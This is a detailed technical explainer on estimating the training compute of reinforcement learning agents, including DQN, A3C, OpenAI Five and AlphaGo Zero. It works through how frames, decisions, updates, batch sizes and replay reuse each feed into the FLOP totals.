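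*An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (Zheng, Lyle and colleagues, 2026) measures the size of a network by the training FLOP per frame and multiplies by the number of frames to get the total, so it needs no separate *k*. The paper uses this measure because the language-model formula of 6 FLOP per weight does not fit its convolutional networks. The measure suits the paper's algorithm, A2C, a close relative of A3C that learns from each frame once. For DQN, the FLOP per frame would also depend on how many times the program draws each transition from memory, which depends on the training schedule.

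## Counting updates and batches

One update of the 2013 Atari network takes about 0.65 billion FLOP. A run's total also depends on the number of updates, *U*, which is the least certain factor in the estimate. Correcting the number of channels or the factor *k* changes the total by less than a third, but defensible values of *U* differ by a factor of four.

OpenAI's full calculation for DQN fits on one line:

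2.5 million multiply-adds × 5 million updates × 32 transitions × 2 × 3 = 2.4 × 10¹⁵ FLOP

OpenAI reported the result as 2.3 × 10¹⁵ FLOP, or 2.7 × 10⁻⁵ petaflop/s-days. The two figures agree, because a petaflop/s-day is 8.64 × 10¹⁹ operations, and 2.3 × 10¹⁵ divided by that is 2.66 × 10⁻⁵. A machine that performs 10¹⁵ operations a second would take 2.3 seconds.

### Tracing the 5 million

OpenAI does not explain where the figure of 5 million updates comes from, but the likely source is the learning curves in the 2013 paper. Mnih and colleagues plot the agent's progress on Breakout and Seaquest from 0 to 100 training epochs. The caption defines an epoch as 50,000 minibatch updates, so 100 epochs equal 5 million updates. Mnih and colleagues may instead have given OpenAI the number directly.

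The text of the 2013 paper instead gives the length of training as 10 million frames. Converting frames to updates requires the frame skip and the number of updates per decision. The frame skip is the number of emulator frames for which the agent repeats each action. It was 4 in every game except Space Invaders, where it was 3. The published algorithm makes one update per decision.

The word "frame" is ambiguous. If it means an image produced by the emulator, 10 million frames are about 46 hours of play, during which there were 2.5 million decisions and 2.5 million updates. If it means an image that the agent saw, there were 10 million decisions and 10 million updates, and the emulator produced 40 million images, or nearly eight days of play. The 5 million in OpenAI's calculation matches neither update count.

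| Basis for the number of updates | Updates | Total with *k* = 3 | Total with *k* = 3.45 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million emulator frames, one update per decision | 2.5 million | 1.4 × 10¹⁵ | 1.6 × 10¹⁵ |
| 100 epochs of 50,000 updates | 5 million | 2.8 × 10¹⁵ | 3.3 × 10¹⁵ |
| 10 million frames seen by the agent, one update per decision | 10 million | 5.7 × 10¹⁵ | 6.5 × 10¹⁵ |

These totals are for the four-channel network and one game with a frame skip of 4. With the frame skip of 3 used for Space Invaders, 10 million emulator frames would give 3.3 million decisions, so the total in the top row would be a third higher.

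The 2013 paper is ambiguous about whether a frame is any emulator frame or only an image that the agent saw. Mnih and colleagues write that the agent sees every fourth frame and repeats its action on the skipped ones, which implies that skipped images count as frames. But they also write that the replay memory holds one million frames. The program stores one transition per decision, so a million emulator frames would be only 250,000 transitions. The one million figure makes more sense if a frame is an image that the agent saw.

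The learning curves are better evidence because they measure updates directly. A run of 2.5 million updates would end at epoch 50, but the curves continue to epoch 100. If the caption is right, the runs on Breakout and Seaquest therefore had at least 5 million updates. The number could be higher, since the curves might cover only the first half of a run of 10 million.

The published algorithm is weaker evidence of the update rate than it looks. Roderick, MacGlashan and Tellex (2017), in *Implementing the Deep Q-Network*, compared DeepMind's 2015 paper with the code DeepMind released for it. The algorithm printed in that paper makes one update per decision, like the 2013 version, but the code makes one update every four decisions. If the 2013 program made one update every two decisions, 10 million frames seen by the agent would give 5 million updates, and the 2013 paper's figures would be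 consistent. This is a guess, though, and two updates per decision would fit equally well if the 10 million frames were emulator frames.

Sygnowski and Michalewski (2016), in *Learning from the memory of Atari 2600*, reran the 2013 set-up using another researcher's version of the program. They kept the published settings except for a replay memory about a tenth of the size, and their learning curves also run to 100 epochs. This suggests that other researchers took 100 epochs as the length of training, but they could have read that figure off the same graphs, so the rerun does not settle the question.

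Five million is therefore the best estimate, though it is more likely to be too low than too high. The total for 10 million updates with *k* = 3.45 is 2.8 times OpenAI's published figure, close to the limit of the "factor 2-3" that OpenAI aimed for.

### Frames and decisions in other papers

The same ambiguity is common in the Atari literature. *Go-Explore* (2019) distinguishes "game frames", which the emulator produces, from "training frames", which the agent sees and acts on. Each training frame usually corresponds to four game frames, and according to the appendix, it can be hard to tell which kind a paper reports.

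In *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment*, Machado, Bellemare and colleagues (2018) reviewed how researchers used the standard Atari test suite. They define a frame as a sixtieth of a second and recommend including skipped frames when reporting the amount of training, since papers treated frame skipping inconsistently. Some early work instead trained each agent for a fixed number of episodes, or complete games. Episode counts are even less useful for estimating compute, because a better agent survives longer in many games, so two agents trained for the same number of episodes can have made very different numbers of decisions.

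Training compute depends on the number of decisions and updates, though emulator frames are a sensible unit for comparing how much experience agents have had. *Human-Level Control without Server-Grade Hardware* (2021) gives the length of DeepMind's 2015 runs as 200 million frames per game. Roderick and colleagues, repeating the experiment, trained for 50 million steps of four frames each, which is the same amount of play. Counting those 200 million frames as decisions would overestimate the compute fourfold.

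The frame skip also varies between papers. At a skip of 5, another common value, 200 million emulator frames contain only 40 million decisions. Orenstein, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Agents That Reason About Their Computation*, trained a version of DQN that chooses whether to hold each action for 5, 10, 20 or 40 emulator frames. They gave it and an ordinary DQN the same 40 million decisions, reasoning that decisions track floating-point operations and do not depend on the hardware. The ordinary agent made 12 decisions per second of play, while the new one averaged 3.6. At that rate, 40 million decisions cover about 670 million emulator frames, so a comparison by frames would make the new agent's training budget look more than three times as large as the ordinary agent's.

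"Frame" can also be ambiguous in descriptions of the network's input. Sygnowski and Michalewski describe the 2013 agent as learning from all four images produced while an action lasts. Roderick and colleagues found that the 2015 code stacks the last four images the agent saw, which are spaced four emulator frames apart. Four consecutive images span a twentieth of a second from first to last, while the spaced images span a fifth of a second. This may affect how well an agent plays, but it doesn't change the size of the input, so a forward pass takes the same number of operations.

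### How batch size enters

The learning part of the formula, *F* × *k* × *B* × *U*, depends on the batch size *B* and the number of updates *U* only through their product. This product is the number of transitions the program processes, counting repeats. For DQN, with a batch size of 32 and 5 million updates, it is 32 × 5 million = 160 million.

If the number of updates is fixed at 5 million, doubling the batch size from 32 to 64 doubles the number of transitions processed and raises the total from 2.8 × 10¹⁵ to 5.7 × 10¹⁵ FLOP. If the number of transitions is instead fixed at 160 million, the same change halves the number of updates and leaves the total almost unchanged. The only saving is in the optimiser, which runs half as often, so its share of the total falls from 0.9 to about 0.5 per cent.

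Papers on supervised training usually report the number of examples processed, so a reader can estimate the compute without knowing the batch size. Papers on reinforcement learning often report the number of updates or decisions instead, so an error in the batch size changes the estimate by the same factor. Each of DQN's 5 million updates used 32 transitions, so mistaking them for 5 million transitions would make the estimate 32 times too low.

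### How often the program uses each transition

The average number of times that the program draws a stored transition from memory is

$$R = \frac{B \times U}{T}$$

where *T* is the number of decisions, each of which adds one transition. One update per decision gives *R* = 32, and one update every four decisions gives 8. If the 2013 program made 5 million updates, *R* was 64 with 2.5 million decisions and 16 with 10 million.

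The closest equivalent in supervised training is the number of epochs. An image classifier trained for 90 epochs, as AlexNet was in OpenAI's calculation, processes each image 90 times. On DQN's learning curves, an "epoch" is a fixed block of 50,000 updates, or 1.6 million draws, rather than a pass through a dataset.

DQN draws transitions at random, so it uses some more often than others. Suppose the memory is full with a million transitions and the program makes one update per decision. A new transition stays in memory for a million decisions, and each update draws 32 of the million stored, so the program draws that transition 32 times on average, with a standard deviation of about √32, or 5.7.

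Transitions from the start of training get more use, because the memory is still small and the program has few others to choose from. If updates begin at once, the expected number of draws for the transition stored at decision *t*, within the first million, is

$$32 \left( \ln\frac{1{,}000{,}000}{t} + \frac{t}{1{,}000{,}000} \right)$$

The logarithm covers the period in which the memory fills up, and the other term covers the time from then until the program discards the transition. The formula gives about 220 draws for the thousandth transition and an average of 48 for the first million. Transitions from the last million decisions average only 16, because training ends before the program discards them. These differences cancel, so the average over the whole run is still 32.

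This imbalance is one reason for a warm-up, a period in which the agent plays at random and the program makes no updates. Roderick and colleagues found a warm-up of 50,000 steps in the 2015 code and explained that it was meant to avoid overfitting to early experience. In the example above, this warm-up would cut the expected number of draws for the thousandth transition from about 220 to 96.

Updating the network only once every four transitions saves compute. Roderick and colleagues suggest that it also keeps the memory closer to the agent's current way of playing and may reduce overfitting.

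### Trading updates against data

Rybkin and colleagues trained agents on 12 simulated control tasks, mostly involving robots, to measure how far extra updates can replace extra play. They varied the updates-to-data ratio σ, the number of updates per piece of experience. This ratio equals *U*/*T*, so it is 1 for DQN's published algorithm and 0.25 for the 2015 code.

They found that the best batch size shrinks as σ rises. They attribute this to overfitting, since a large batch and a high σ both make the program reuse the same experience more often. To measure overfitting, they compared the network's error on transitions drawn at random from memory with its error on the 16 newest. Smaller batches reduced the gap between the two errors.

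For the tasks in DeepMind Control, a set of simulated bodies that learn to stand, walk or run, the fitted curves are

$$B \propto \sigma^{-0.47}, \qquad D \propto 1 + \left(\frac{\sigma}{0.45}\right)^{-0.74}$$

where *B* is the best batch size and *D* is the amount of data needed to reach a given score. For OpenAI Gym, another set of simulated tasks, the exponents are −0.33 and −0.69, and 4.02 replaces 0.45. On one running task in DeepMind Control, the best batch size falls from 560 at σ = 1 to 208 at σ = 8.

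The fits give the following multiples of the values at σ = 1, using the paper's formula in which compute is proportional to *B* × σ × *D*:

| Tasks | σ | Batch size | Data needed | Compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind Control | 0.25 | 1.92 | 1.64 | 0.79 |
| DeepMind Control | 8 | 0.38 | 0.72 | 2.17 |
| OpenAI Gym | 0.25 | 1.58 | 2.16 | 0.85 |
| OpenAI Gym | 8 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 1.81 |

Making eight times as many updates per piece of data therefore only roughly doubles the compute, because the batches are smaller and the agent reaches the target score with less data. On DeepMind Control, if the batch size had stayed fixed and the agent had still needed 28 per cent less data, the compute would have increased by a factor of 5.8.

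The compute column covers only the critic. This omission matters because the program updates the actor once per piece of data whatever the value of σ, and each actor update takes slightly more compute than a critic update. Assuming the two networks are the same size and use the same batches, raising σ from 1 to 8 would increase their combined compute by only 13 per cent on DeepMind Control and reduce it by 5 per cent on OpenAI Gym. Lowering σ to 0.25 would roughly double the combined compute on both, because the agent would need more data and every piece would still require an actor update.

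DQN has no actor, so the critic-only figures are the fairer comparison for it. But the exponents come from different algorithms, networks and tasks, so they are not a sound basis for predicting how an Atari agent would respond. They do show that designers choose batch size and σ together. An estimate that combines the batch size from one version of an agent with the number of updates from another may therefore describe a run that no designer would have chosen.

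The ratio can also be far below 1. Rybkin and colleagues tried values of σ from 1/1,024 down to 1/65,536 in Isaac Gym, a simulator that runs many copies of a task at once and produces data with very little compute. Their largest batch there was 8,192, so at the lowest ratio the program used each transition at most 0.125 times on average, and most transitions were never used in an update. Assuming one use per transition at that ratio would overestimate the compute for learning at least eightfold.

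### Checklist for reading a training schedule

- Does the paper count emulator frames or decisions? Emulator frames need dividing by the frame skip, which is usually 4 or 5 and can differ between games. If the paper also gives the hours of play, the two can be checked against each other at 60 emulator frames a second.
- How many updates does the program make per decision? The list of settings or the released code is a safer source than the printed algorithm. If the paper gives the number of updates directly, no conversion is necessary.
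- When does learning start? Decisions made during the warm-up produce no updates. A warm-up of 50,000 decisions is only 0.1 per cent of a run of 50 million, but it would be half of a run of 100,000.
- How many games and seeds does the total cover? A seed is the starting point for a program's random numbers, and researchers often repeat a run with several. OpenAI's figure for DQN covers one run on one game. Mnih and colleagues trained a separate network for each of seven games, which at 5 million updates each comes to 2.0 × 10¹⁶ FLOP with *k* = 3. Orenstein and colleagues used ten seeds per game. Sygnowski and Michalewski reported 30 training runs but carried out more than 100, so even a complete count of the published runs can leave out most of the compute that a project used.

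## A complete estimate for the 2015 Atari agent

In February 2015 DeepMind published a larger version of DQN in the *Nature* paper *Human-level control through deep reinforcement learning*. It trained a separate network for each of 49 Atari games. Epoch AI's 2026 listing includes this agent but not its training compute. Counting operations from the published settings gives about 2.7 × 10¹⁶ FLOP of learning per game, and about 1.4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP for all 49 games including the compute used to choose actions.

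The 2015 agent's settings are much better documented than the 2013 agent's, because DeepMind released the program and several later papers reused and described the agent's schedule.

### The network

The 2015 network has three convolutional layers instead of two, and more filters in each. Van Hasselt and colleagues used the same network for Double DQN and listed its dimensions. The input is still a stack of four grey 84 × 84 images. The third layer has 3 × 3 filters with a stride of 1, so each side of its output grid is (9 − 3)/1 + 1 = 7.

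| Layer | Output | Weights | Multiply-adds, one forward pass | Multiply-adds, learning from one transition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolution, 32 filters of 8 × 8, stride 4 | 20 × 20 × 32 | 8,192 | 3,276,800 | 9,830,400 |
| Convolution, 64 filters of 4 × 4, stride 2 | 9 × 9 × 64 | 32,768 | 2,654,208 | 10,616,832 |
| Convolution, 64 filters of 3 × 3, stride 1 | 7 × 7 × 64 | 36,864 | 1,806,336 | 7,225,344 |
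| Fully connected | 512 | 1,605,632 | 1,605,632 | 6,422,528 |
| Output, 18 moves | 18 | 9,216 | 9,216 | 36,864 |
| Total | | 1,692,672 | 9,352,192 | 34,131,968 |

A forward pass takes 9.35 million multiply-adds, so *F* is 18.7 million FLOP, a little over three times the figure for the 2013 network. For games with fewer legal moves, *F* is lower by less than 0.1 per cent.

These counts assume no padding, which can be checked against the number of weights. Padding that enlarged the three grids to 21 × 21, 11 × 11 and 11 × 11 would raise the forward pass by 71 per cent, to 16.0 million multiply-adds, and the number of weights from 1.69 million to about 4.05 million. Van Hasselt and colleagues put the whole network at approximately 1.5 million parameters, which only roughly matches the unpadded count but rules out the padded one.

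The last column of the table includes the target pass and leaves out the input gradients for the first layer. That layer accounts for 35 per cent of the forward pass, down from 55 per cent in 2013, so *k* = 4 − 0.35 = 3.65.

DeepMind's released program, *DQN 3.0*, confirms most of this factor. For each minibatch, it runs the target network on the next states, then the main network on the current states, and then a backward pass through the main network. According to a comment in the code, the forward calls are in an odd order because "we only need 2". The program runs the target network on all 32 next states and multiplies the result by zero where a game has ended, so those transitions save no compute.

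The value of *k* for the first layer is less certain. DeepMind wrote the program for the Torch 7 framework, whose standard backward call also computes gradients for the network's input unless the programmer switches this off. If DeepMind left it on, the program computed those gradients without using them, and *k* was 4 for this layer.

### The schedule

The *Nature* paper gives the length of training as 50 million frames, or around 38 days of game experience. These "frames" must be decisions, each held for four emulator frames, because at 60 emulator frames a second, 50 million last only 9.6 days and 200 million last 38.6 days.

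Later papers give the same number of training steps. Van Hasselt and colleagues, who copied the training conditions at DeepMind, give 50 million steps, or 200 million frames. *Dopamine* (Castro, Moitra and colleagues, 2018) describes a Google software package with settings for reproducing the *Nature* agent. The settings divide training into 200 blocks of 250,000 steps, for a total of 50 million.

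The best evidence for the number of updates is the code. Roderick and colleagues found that it makes one update every four decisions, whereas the printed algorithm makes one per decision. *Prioritized Experience Replay* (Schaul, Quan and colleagues, 2015), another DeepMind paper, describes the same schedule for its DQN baseline, which trains on one minibatch of 32 transitions for every four new ones and so uses each transition eight times on average. That average is evidence that each learning step used one minibatch. *DQN 3.0* has a setting for this number, and two minibatches would have made the average 16.

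The run therefore had 50 million / 4 = 12.5 million updates, which processed 400 million transitions, counting repeats. The warm-up of 50,000 decisions is too short to affect the estimate noticeably. Castro and colleagues list it as 200,000 frames because they convert everything in their table to emulator frames.

The main learning file in the released code contains fallback values of 1 for both the batch size and the number of decisions between updates. These apply only when the launch script doesn't supply a value, and according to the instructions for *DQN 3.0*, the options are set in the launch scripts. A reader who opened only the main learning file and used the fallback values would count 50 million updates of one transition each, and the total would be eight times too low.

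Some settings that can greatly affect the scores have no effect on this count. DeepMind's program treats the loss of a life as the end of an episode, while Castro and colleagues by default wait until the game is over. They found that this choice can change reported performance dramatically, although less so for DQN. Either way, the agent makes 50 million decisions and the program makes 12.5 million updates, so the compute is practically the same.

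### The total for one game

The learning compute is

18.7 million FLOP × 3.65 × 32 transitions × 12.5 million updates = 2.73 × 10¹⁶ FLOP

The result is 2.24 × 10¹⁶ with OpenAI's factor of 3 and 2.99 × 10¹⁶ with *k* = 4. The remaining uncertainty about *k* therefore changes the estimate by about 10 per cent, or by a third if the factor of 3 is counted as an alternative convention. The uncertainty was larger for the 2013 agent, where the number of updates alone was uncertain by a factor of four.

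Three smaller items come on top:

- Choosing actions takes at most 50 million forward passes, or 9.4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP, which is about 3 per cent of the learning compute.
- The optimiser takes about 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP, or 1.5 per cent. *DQN 3.0* uses a heavier form of RMSProp than the standard one. It keeps running averages of both the gradient and the squared gradient, and as written it performs about 19 operations per weight.
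- Preparing the images takes about 0.04 per cent. The program converts each screen to grey and shrinks it directly to 84 × 84, without the cropping step of 2013.

Learning and acting together come to 2.8 × 10¹⁶ FLOP, or 3.3 × 10⁻⁴ petaflop/s-days. A machine that performed 10¹⁵ operations a second would finish in 28 seconds.

The right figure for this agent in a list such as Epoch AI's depends on the convention the neighbouring entries follow. Epoch AI lists the 2013 agent at 2.8 × 10¹⁵ FLOP, which matches a count that includes the factor of 3 and excludes acting. The same count for the 2015 agent gives 2.2 × 10¹⁶ FLOP, or 7.9 times as much. The larger network contributes a factor of 3.15 and the longer schedule a factor of 2.5, since the program processed 400 million transitions instead of 160 million. The factor of 2.5 is uncertain because the 2013 schedule is uncertain. If the earlier agent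 made 10 million updates rather than 5 million, the 2015 run took only about four times as much compute.

### What the plausible misreadings do

The table applies *k* = 3.65 to several schedules that a careful reader could infer from the *Nature* paper or a later description of it.

| Reading | Decisions | Updates | Learning compute per game | Multiple of the correct total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
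| 50 million decisions, one update every four | 50 million | 12.5 million | 2.7 × 10¹⁶ | 1 |
| 50 million emulator frames, one update every four decisions | 12.5 million | 3.1 million | 6.8 × 10¹⁵ | ¼ |
| 50 million decisions, one update per decision | 50 million | 50 million | 1.1 × 10¹⁷ | 4 |
| 50 million emulator frames, one update per decision | 12.5 million | 12.5 million | 2.7 × 10¹⁶ | 1 |
| 200 million decisions, one update every four | 200 million | 50 million | 1.1 × 10¹⁷ | 4 |
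| 200 million decisions, one update per decision | 200 million | 200 million | 4.4 × 10¹⁷ | 16 |

The highest total is 64 times the lowest, although every row uses the same network and batch size. In the fourth row, someone mistakes decisions for emulator frames and also trusts the printed algorithm. Each error is a factor of four, and they cancel in the learning compute, but the compute for choosing actions is still a quarter of what it should be. Agreement between two estimates is therefore weak evidence that either person read the schedule correctly.

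Two published numbers can rule out all five wrong readings. The run should contain about 38 days of play, and the program should use each transition eight times on average. The fourth row gives only 9.6 days of play. The third gives the correct amount of play but implies 32 uses per transition.

"50 million frames" can mean something different in other papers. *Generalization and Regularization in DQN* (2018) uses the same network architecture, a batch size of 32 and one update every four decisions, and some of its experiments also last 50 million frames. But it counts emulator frames and uses a frame skip of 5, so these experiments have 10 million decisions and 2.5 million updates, as its appendix states. At the compute per update calculated above, that is 5.5 × 10¹⁵ FLOP, a fifth of the compute of the *Nature* run.

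### One game or 49

Multiplying 2.8 × 10¹⁶ FLOP by 49 gives 1.4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, or 0.016 petaflop/s-days. Both FLOP counts are legitimate answers to how much compute DQN took, and the choice between them matters more than any misreading in the table.

The per-game figure is the compute used to train one network, so it is the right number for a chart on which each point is a single model. OpenAI's 2018 entry for DQN also uses a per-game figure. A separate network was trained for each game, so no single network took 1.4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP to train.

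The suite total is the compute behind the paper's main result. DeepMind claimed that one algorithm, with one set of settings, could learn many different games, which no single run could have shown. Choosing between the per-game total and the suite total can reverse a comparison with another system. Epoch AI's figure for AlexNet, 4.7 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, is about 17 times the per-game total but a third of the suite total. Anyone giving an estimate should therefore say which total it is.

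Suite totals also depend on the number of games and repetitions, which vary between papers. Schaul and colleagues report results on 57 games. Castro and colleagues trained each of four agents five times on 60 games, so DQN alone required 300 runs, about six times as many as one run on each of the 49 games.

The research took more than 1.4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, because that figure leaves out the runs DeepMind made while developing the agent and choosing its settings. Stooke and Abbeel (2019), in *Doing More with More*, a survey of large reinforcement learning projects, warn that such projects need "significant multiples" of the resources listed for the final run. They give no number for DQN, so any multiplier would be a guess.

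### Counting decisions instead of operations

Orenstein and colleagues avoid most of these conversions by measuring compute in decisions. Their DQN baseline trains on 200 million emulator frames, like the 2015 agent, but with a frame skip of 5 instead of 4. It therefore makes 40 million decisions and 10 million updates, compared with the 2015 agent's 50 million and 12.5 million. If it uses the 2015 network and batch size, the baseline needs 2.2 × 10¹⁶ FLOP for learning, 20 per cent less than the original for the same number of frames.

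Under the 2015 schedule, the agent runs one forward pass to choose each action and learns from an average of eight transitions per decision. Learning from one transition takes as much compute as 3.65 forward passes, so each decision takes the equivalent of 30.2 forward passes on average, or 565 million FLOP.

The measure works well within Orenstein and colleagues' experiments. Their new agent chooses among four durations for every move, which can increase the number of outputs from 18 to 72, but this adds only 0.3 per cent to the compute for a forward pass. Both agents make the same number of decisions and updates, although the new one played through between 262 million emulator frames (in Double Dunk) and 1,341 million (in Freeway).

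Comparisons between papers are harder, because agents that make the same number of decisions can use different amounts of compute, depending on the algorithm and the update schedule. With the 2015 network, making one update per decision would raise the compute per decision from 30.2 to 117.8 forward equivalents, nearly four times as much. Switching to Double DQN instead, with its extra forward pass on the next state, would raise it to 38.2, an increase of 26 per cent.

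## Operations spent producing the experience

Choosing actions takes about 3 per cent as much compute as learning for the 2015 Atari agent, and nearly 500 times as much for AlphaGo Zero. Most of the difference comes from how many times the agent runs its network before each decision and how many times the program later learns from that decision.

An agent that makes *T* decisions and runs its network *p* times for each spends *F* × *p* × *T* operations on acting. Learning takes *F* × *k* × *B* × *U*, so

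$$\frac{\text{acting}}{\text{learning}} = \frac{p\,T}{k\,B\,U} = \frac{p}{k\,R}$$

where *R* = *BU*/*T* is the average number of times the program uses each transition. *F* cancels out as long as the same network plays and learns, so a reader can find out whether acting matters before counting a single layer.

DQN runs its network once per decision, so its ratio is the number of decisions per update divided by *B* × *k*. With one decision per update, the 2013 agent's ratio is 1/(32 × 3.45), or 0.9 per cent. The agent may have made anywhere from 2.5 million to 10 million decisions over its 5 million updates, which puts the ratio between 0.5 and 1.8 per cent. Miscounting the input channels causes a much larger error than this uncertainty does.

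With one pass per decision and a *k* of about 3.5, acting adds less than a tenth to the operation count once the program uses each transition three times. Acting is a substantial part of the total when an agent discards its experience after one use, and it is most of the total when the agent searches ahead before moving.

### Agents that use each transition once

A3C, the 2016 actor-critic, has no replay memory. Usually, 16 copies of the agent run in parallel on one machine, each in its own game. Each copy fetches the shared weights, plays up to five moves, computes gradients from those transitions, applies them to the shared weights and discards the transitions. At any moment the copies are in different situations, which stabilizes learning much as random sampling from replay memory does for DQN. Mnih and colleagues list extra computation per interaction among the drawbacks of replay.

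In A3C, the forward pass that chooses a move can also be used for learning, because each copy keeps its own weights fixed while it plays its five moves and computes the gradients. A program that keeps the intermediate results can go straight to the backward pass; otherwise it has to repeat the forward pass. The published pseudocode is compatible with both approaches. DQN has to run a new forward pass because it learns from old transitions.

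Mnih and colleagues gave A3C the 2015 DQN network, with different outputs, for their main results on 57 Atari games. A forward pass takes 18.7 million FLOP, and a backward pass takes 1.65 times as much. The target pass adds 0.2 forward passes per transition.

They report the length of these runs as four days on 16 processor cores, which does not give the number of decisions. *Pre-training with Non-expert Human Demonstration for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) provides a usable schedule from later A3C experiments: 50 million steps of four emulator frames each, or 200 million frames. On the 2015 network, a run of that length comes to:

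| Program | Forward equivalents per decision | Share of the passes that chose actions | Total FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps the results of the acting pass | 2.85 | 35% | 2.7 × 10¹⁵ |
| Repeats the forward pass | 3.85 | 26% | 3.6 × 10¹⁵ |

The passes that choose actions therefore make up between a quarter and about a third of the total. In the top row, however, those passes are also used for learning, so if a count already includes one forward pass per transition, adding a separate term for acting would count the same work twice.

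The 50 million steps are the total across all 16 copies, so counting them for each copy would make the estimate 16 times too high. The optimiser accounts for a larger share of the compute than it does for DQN, because each update covers only five transitions. With RMSProp at 9 FLOP per weight, 10 million updates take 1.5 × 10¹⁴ FLOP, which adds 4 to 6 per cent.

The 2015 DQN made the same number of decisions as A3C but used 2.8 × 10¹⁶ FLOP per game, about eight to eleven times as much. The difference comes mainly from replay, which lets DQN learn from each transition eight times on average. A3C still scored higher on the 57 games, with a median after four days of 116.6 per cent of the human level, against 47.5 per cent for DQN. How much less compute A3C needed for that result depends on how many emulator frames the four-day runs actually covered. Every further 100 million frames would add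 between 1.3 and 1.8 × 10¹⁵ FLOP. Epoch AI's 2026 listing leaves the A3C entry blank.

Discarding experience after one use saves computation only if generating new experience takes little computation. Mnih and colleagues point out that adding experience replay to their method could make training much faster in TORCS, a car-racing simulator where interacting with the environment took more computation than updating the network.

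### OpenAI Five and the cost of running the game

Simulating Dota 2, a team video game, takes a large amount of computation. OpenAI's system for the game, OpenAI Five, beat the reigning world champions in April 2019 after ten months of training. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* gives a headline figure of 770 ± 50 petaflop/s-days, which covers only optimisation, meaning the gradient updates.

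OpenAI divided the run into segments, starting a new one whenever the network or the batch size changed. For each segment, it multiplied the number of gradient steps by the number of GPUs and by the operations per step on each GPU, as counted by a profiler. The profiler's count included unnecessary work, such as logging and checking for invalid numbers, and excluded computation outside the GPUs. OpenAI estimated that these ambiguities added about 5 per cent uncertainty, and that simplifying the run's history added up to another 5 per cent.

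The appendix also splits the cost of the whole system, in dollars:

| Part of the system | Share of cost |
|---|---|
| GPUs computing updates | about 30% |
| GPUs running forward passes to choose actions | about 30% |
| Ordinary processors simulating the game | about 30% |
| Coordination, evaluation and other overhead | about 10% |

A dollar spent on simulating a game does not buy the same amount of arithmetic as a dollar spent on a GPU, and two GPUs that cost the same can do very different amounts of work. Dividing 770 by 0.3, which gives about 2,570 petaflop/s-days, is therefore not a valid way to calculate the total compute.

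The ratio formula gives a better estimate of the neural network's share. The agent makes one forward pass per decision for each character it controls, and supervised-style updates have a *k* of 3. If the program uses each sample once, acting takes a third as much arithmetic as learning, or about 257 petaflop/s-days, and the network's total is about 1,030. The number of uses per sample varied from 0.8 to 2.7 during the run, so the acting term is between 95 and 320. Acting cost about as much money as learning but probably needed only a third as many operations. One possible reason for the similar cost is that the acting GPUs processed batches of only about 60 observations, while each learning GPU processed nearly 2,000 time steps at once.

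Counting network operations leaves out the computation used to simulate the game. In the training run for the agent that beat the champions, between 80,000 and 172,800 processor cores ran games at once. OpenAI had already reduced this computation by giving the agent lists of numbers describing the game instead of screen images. It estimated that drawing every frame would have required many times more computing for the project. The emulator's arithmetic is negligible for Atari agents, but simulating a modern video game can take as much computation as all the updates.

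### A search before every move

OpenAI Five chooses an action with one forward pass. AlphaGo Zero makes about 1,600 before it plays a single stone. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, describe a network with two outputs: a probability for each possible move, and a value, which predicts the winner. A procedure known as Monte Carlo tree search uses both to look ahead. It builds a tree of possible continuations through repeated simulations, each of which works as follows:

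1. Starting from the current position, the program follows moves already in the tree until it reaches a position that it has not yet examined.
2. It runs the network once on this new position, which yields move probabilities and a value.
3. It returns along the path and updates the average value and visit count of every move on it.

On the way down, the program picks the move *a* with the highest sum

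$$Q(s,a) + c\,P(s,a)\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_b N(s,b)}}{1+N(s,a)}$$

where *Q* is the average value found so far, *P* is the network's probability for the move, *N* is the number of visits and *c* is a constant. The second term favours moves that the network likes but the search has rarely tried. After 1,600 simulations, the program chooses its move according to the visit counts.

The network then trains on these games, learning for each position to match the search's visit proportions and to predict who won. *k* is 3 because an update needs no target pass, since self-play has already produced both targets, and because the first layer is too small a part of the network to affect the backward pass noticeably.

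DeepMind trained two versions, one for about three days and a larger one for about 40 days. According to the methods section, the larger version has one ordinary convolutional layer followed by 39 residual blocks, though it is usually described as having 40 residual blocks. A residual block is a pair of convolutional layers whose input is added to their output. Every layer has 256 filters of size 3 × 3 with a stride of 1. The input is a 19 × 19 board with 17 channels, which record the last eight positions and whose turn it is.

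These layers must use padding, because without it each 3 × 3 layer would shrink the board by two points in each dimension, leaving a single point after nine layers. With padding, each layer in the residual blocks takes 19 × 19 × 256 × 3 × 3 × 256 = 212,926,464 multiply-adds.

| Part of the network | Layers | Multiply-adds |
|---|---|---|
| First convolution | 1 | 14,139,648 |
| 39 residual blocks | 78 | 16,608,264,192 |
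| Move and value outputs | 5 | 631,284 |
| Total | 84 | 16,623,035,124 |

*F* is about 3.3 × 10¹⁰ FLOP, or 1,800 times the figure for the 2015 Atari network. Counting 40 full residual blocks would give 3.4 × 10¹⁰ FLOP.

The 40-day run had 3.1 million updates with a batch size of 2,048, which processed 6.35 billion positions. Learning therefore took

3.32 × 10¹⁰ FLOP × 3 × 2,048 × 3.1 million = 6.3 × 10²⁰ FLOP

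The same run produced 29 million games. At roughly 200 moves a game, self-play took

3.32 × 10¹⁰ FLOP × 1,600 simulations × 200 moves × 29 million = 3.1 × 10²³ FLOP

In petaflop/s-days, learning comes to about 7.3 and self-play to about 3,570, a ratio of 487.

The formula at the start of the section gives the same ratio without the size of the network:

$$\frac{\text{self-play}}{\text{learning}} = \frac{\text{simulations per move}}{3 \times \text{uses per position}}$$

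The 29 million games contain about 5.8 billion positions, so the program trained on each position 1.09 times on average. The ratio of self-play operations to training operations is therefore 1,600/(3 × 1.09) = 487. A larger network would have raised both totals without changing the ratio. Halving the number of simulations, or training on each position twice as often, would have halved the ratio.

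Other systems show how far the ratio can move:

| System | Passes per decision | Uses per transition | *k* | Acting ÷ learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DQN, 2013 | 1 | 32 | 3.45 | 0.009 |
| OpenAI Five | 1 | about 1 | 3 | 0.33 |
| AlphaZero-style training in *Pgx* | 32 | 1 | 3 | 11 |
| AlphaGo Zero, 3 days | 1,600 | 1.46 | 3 | 365 |
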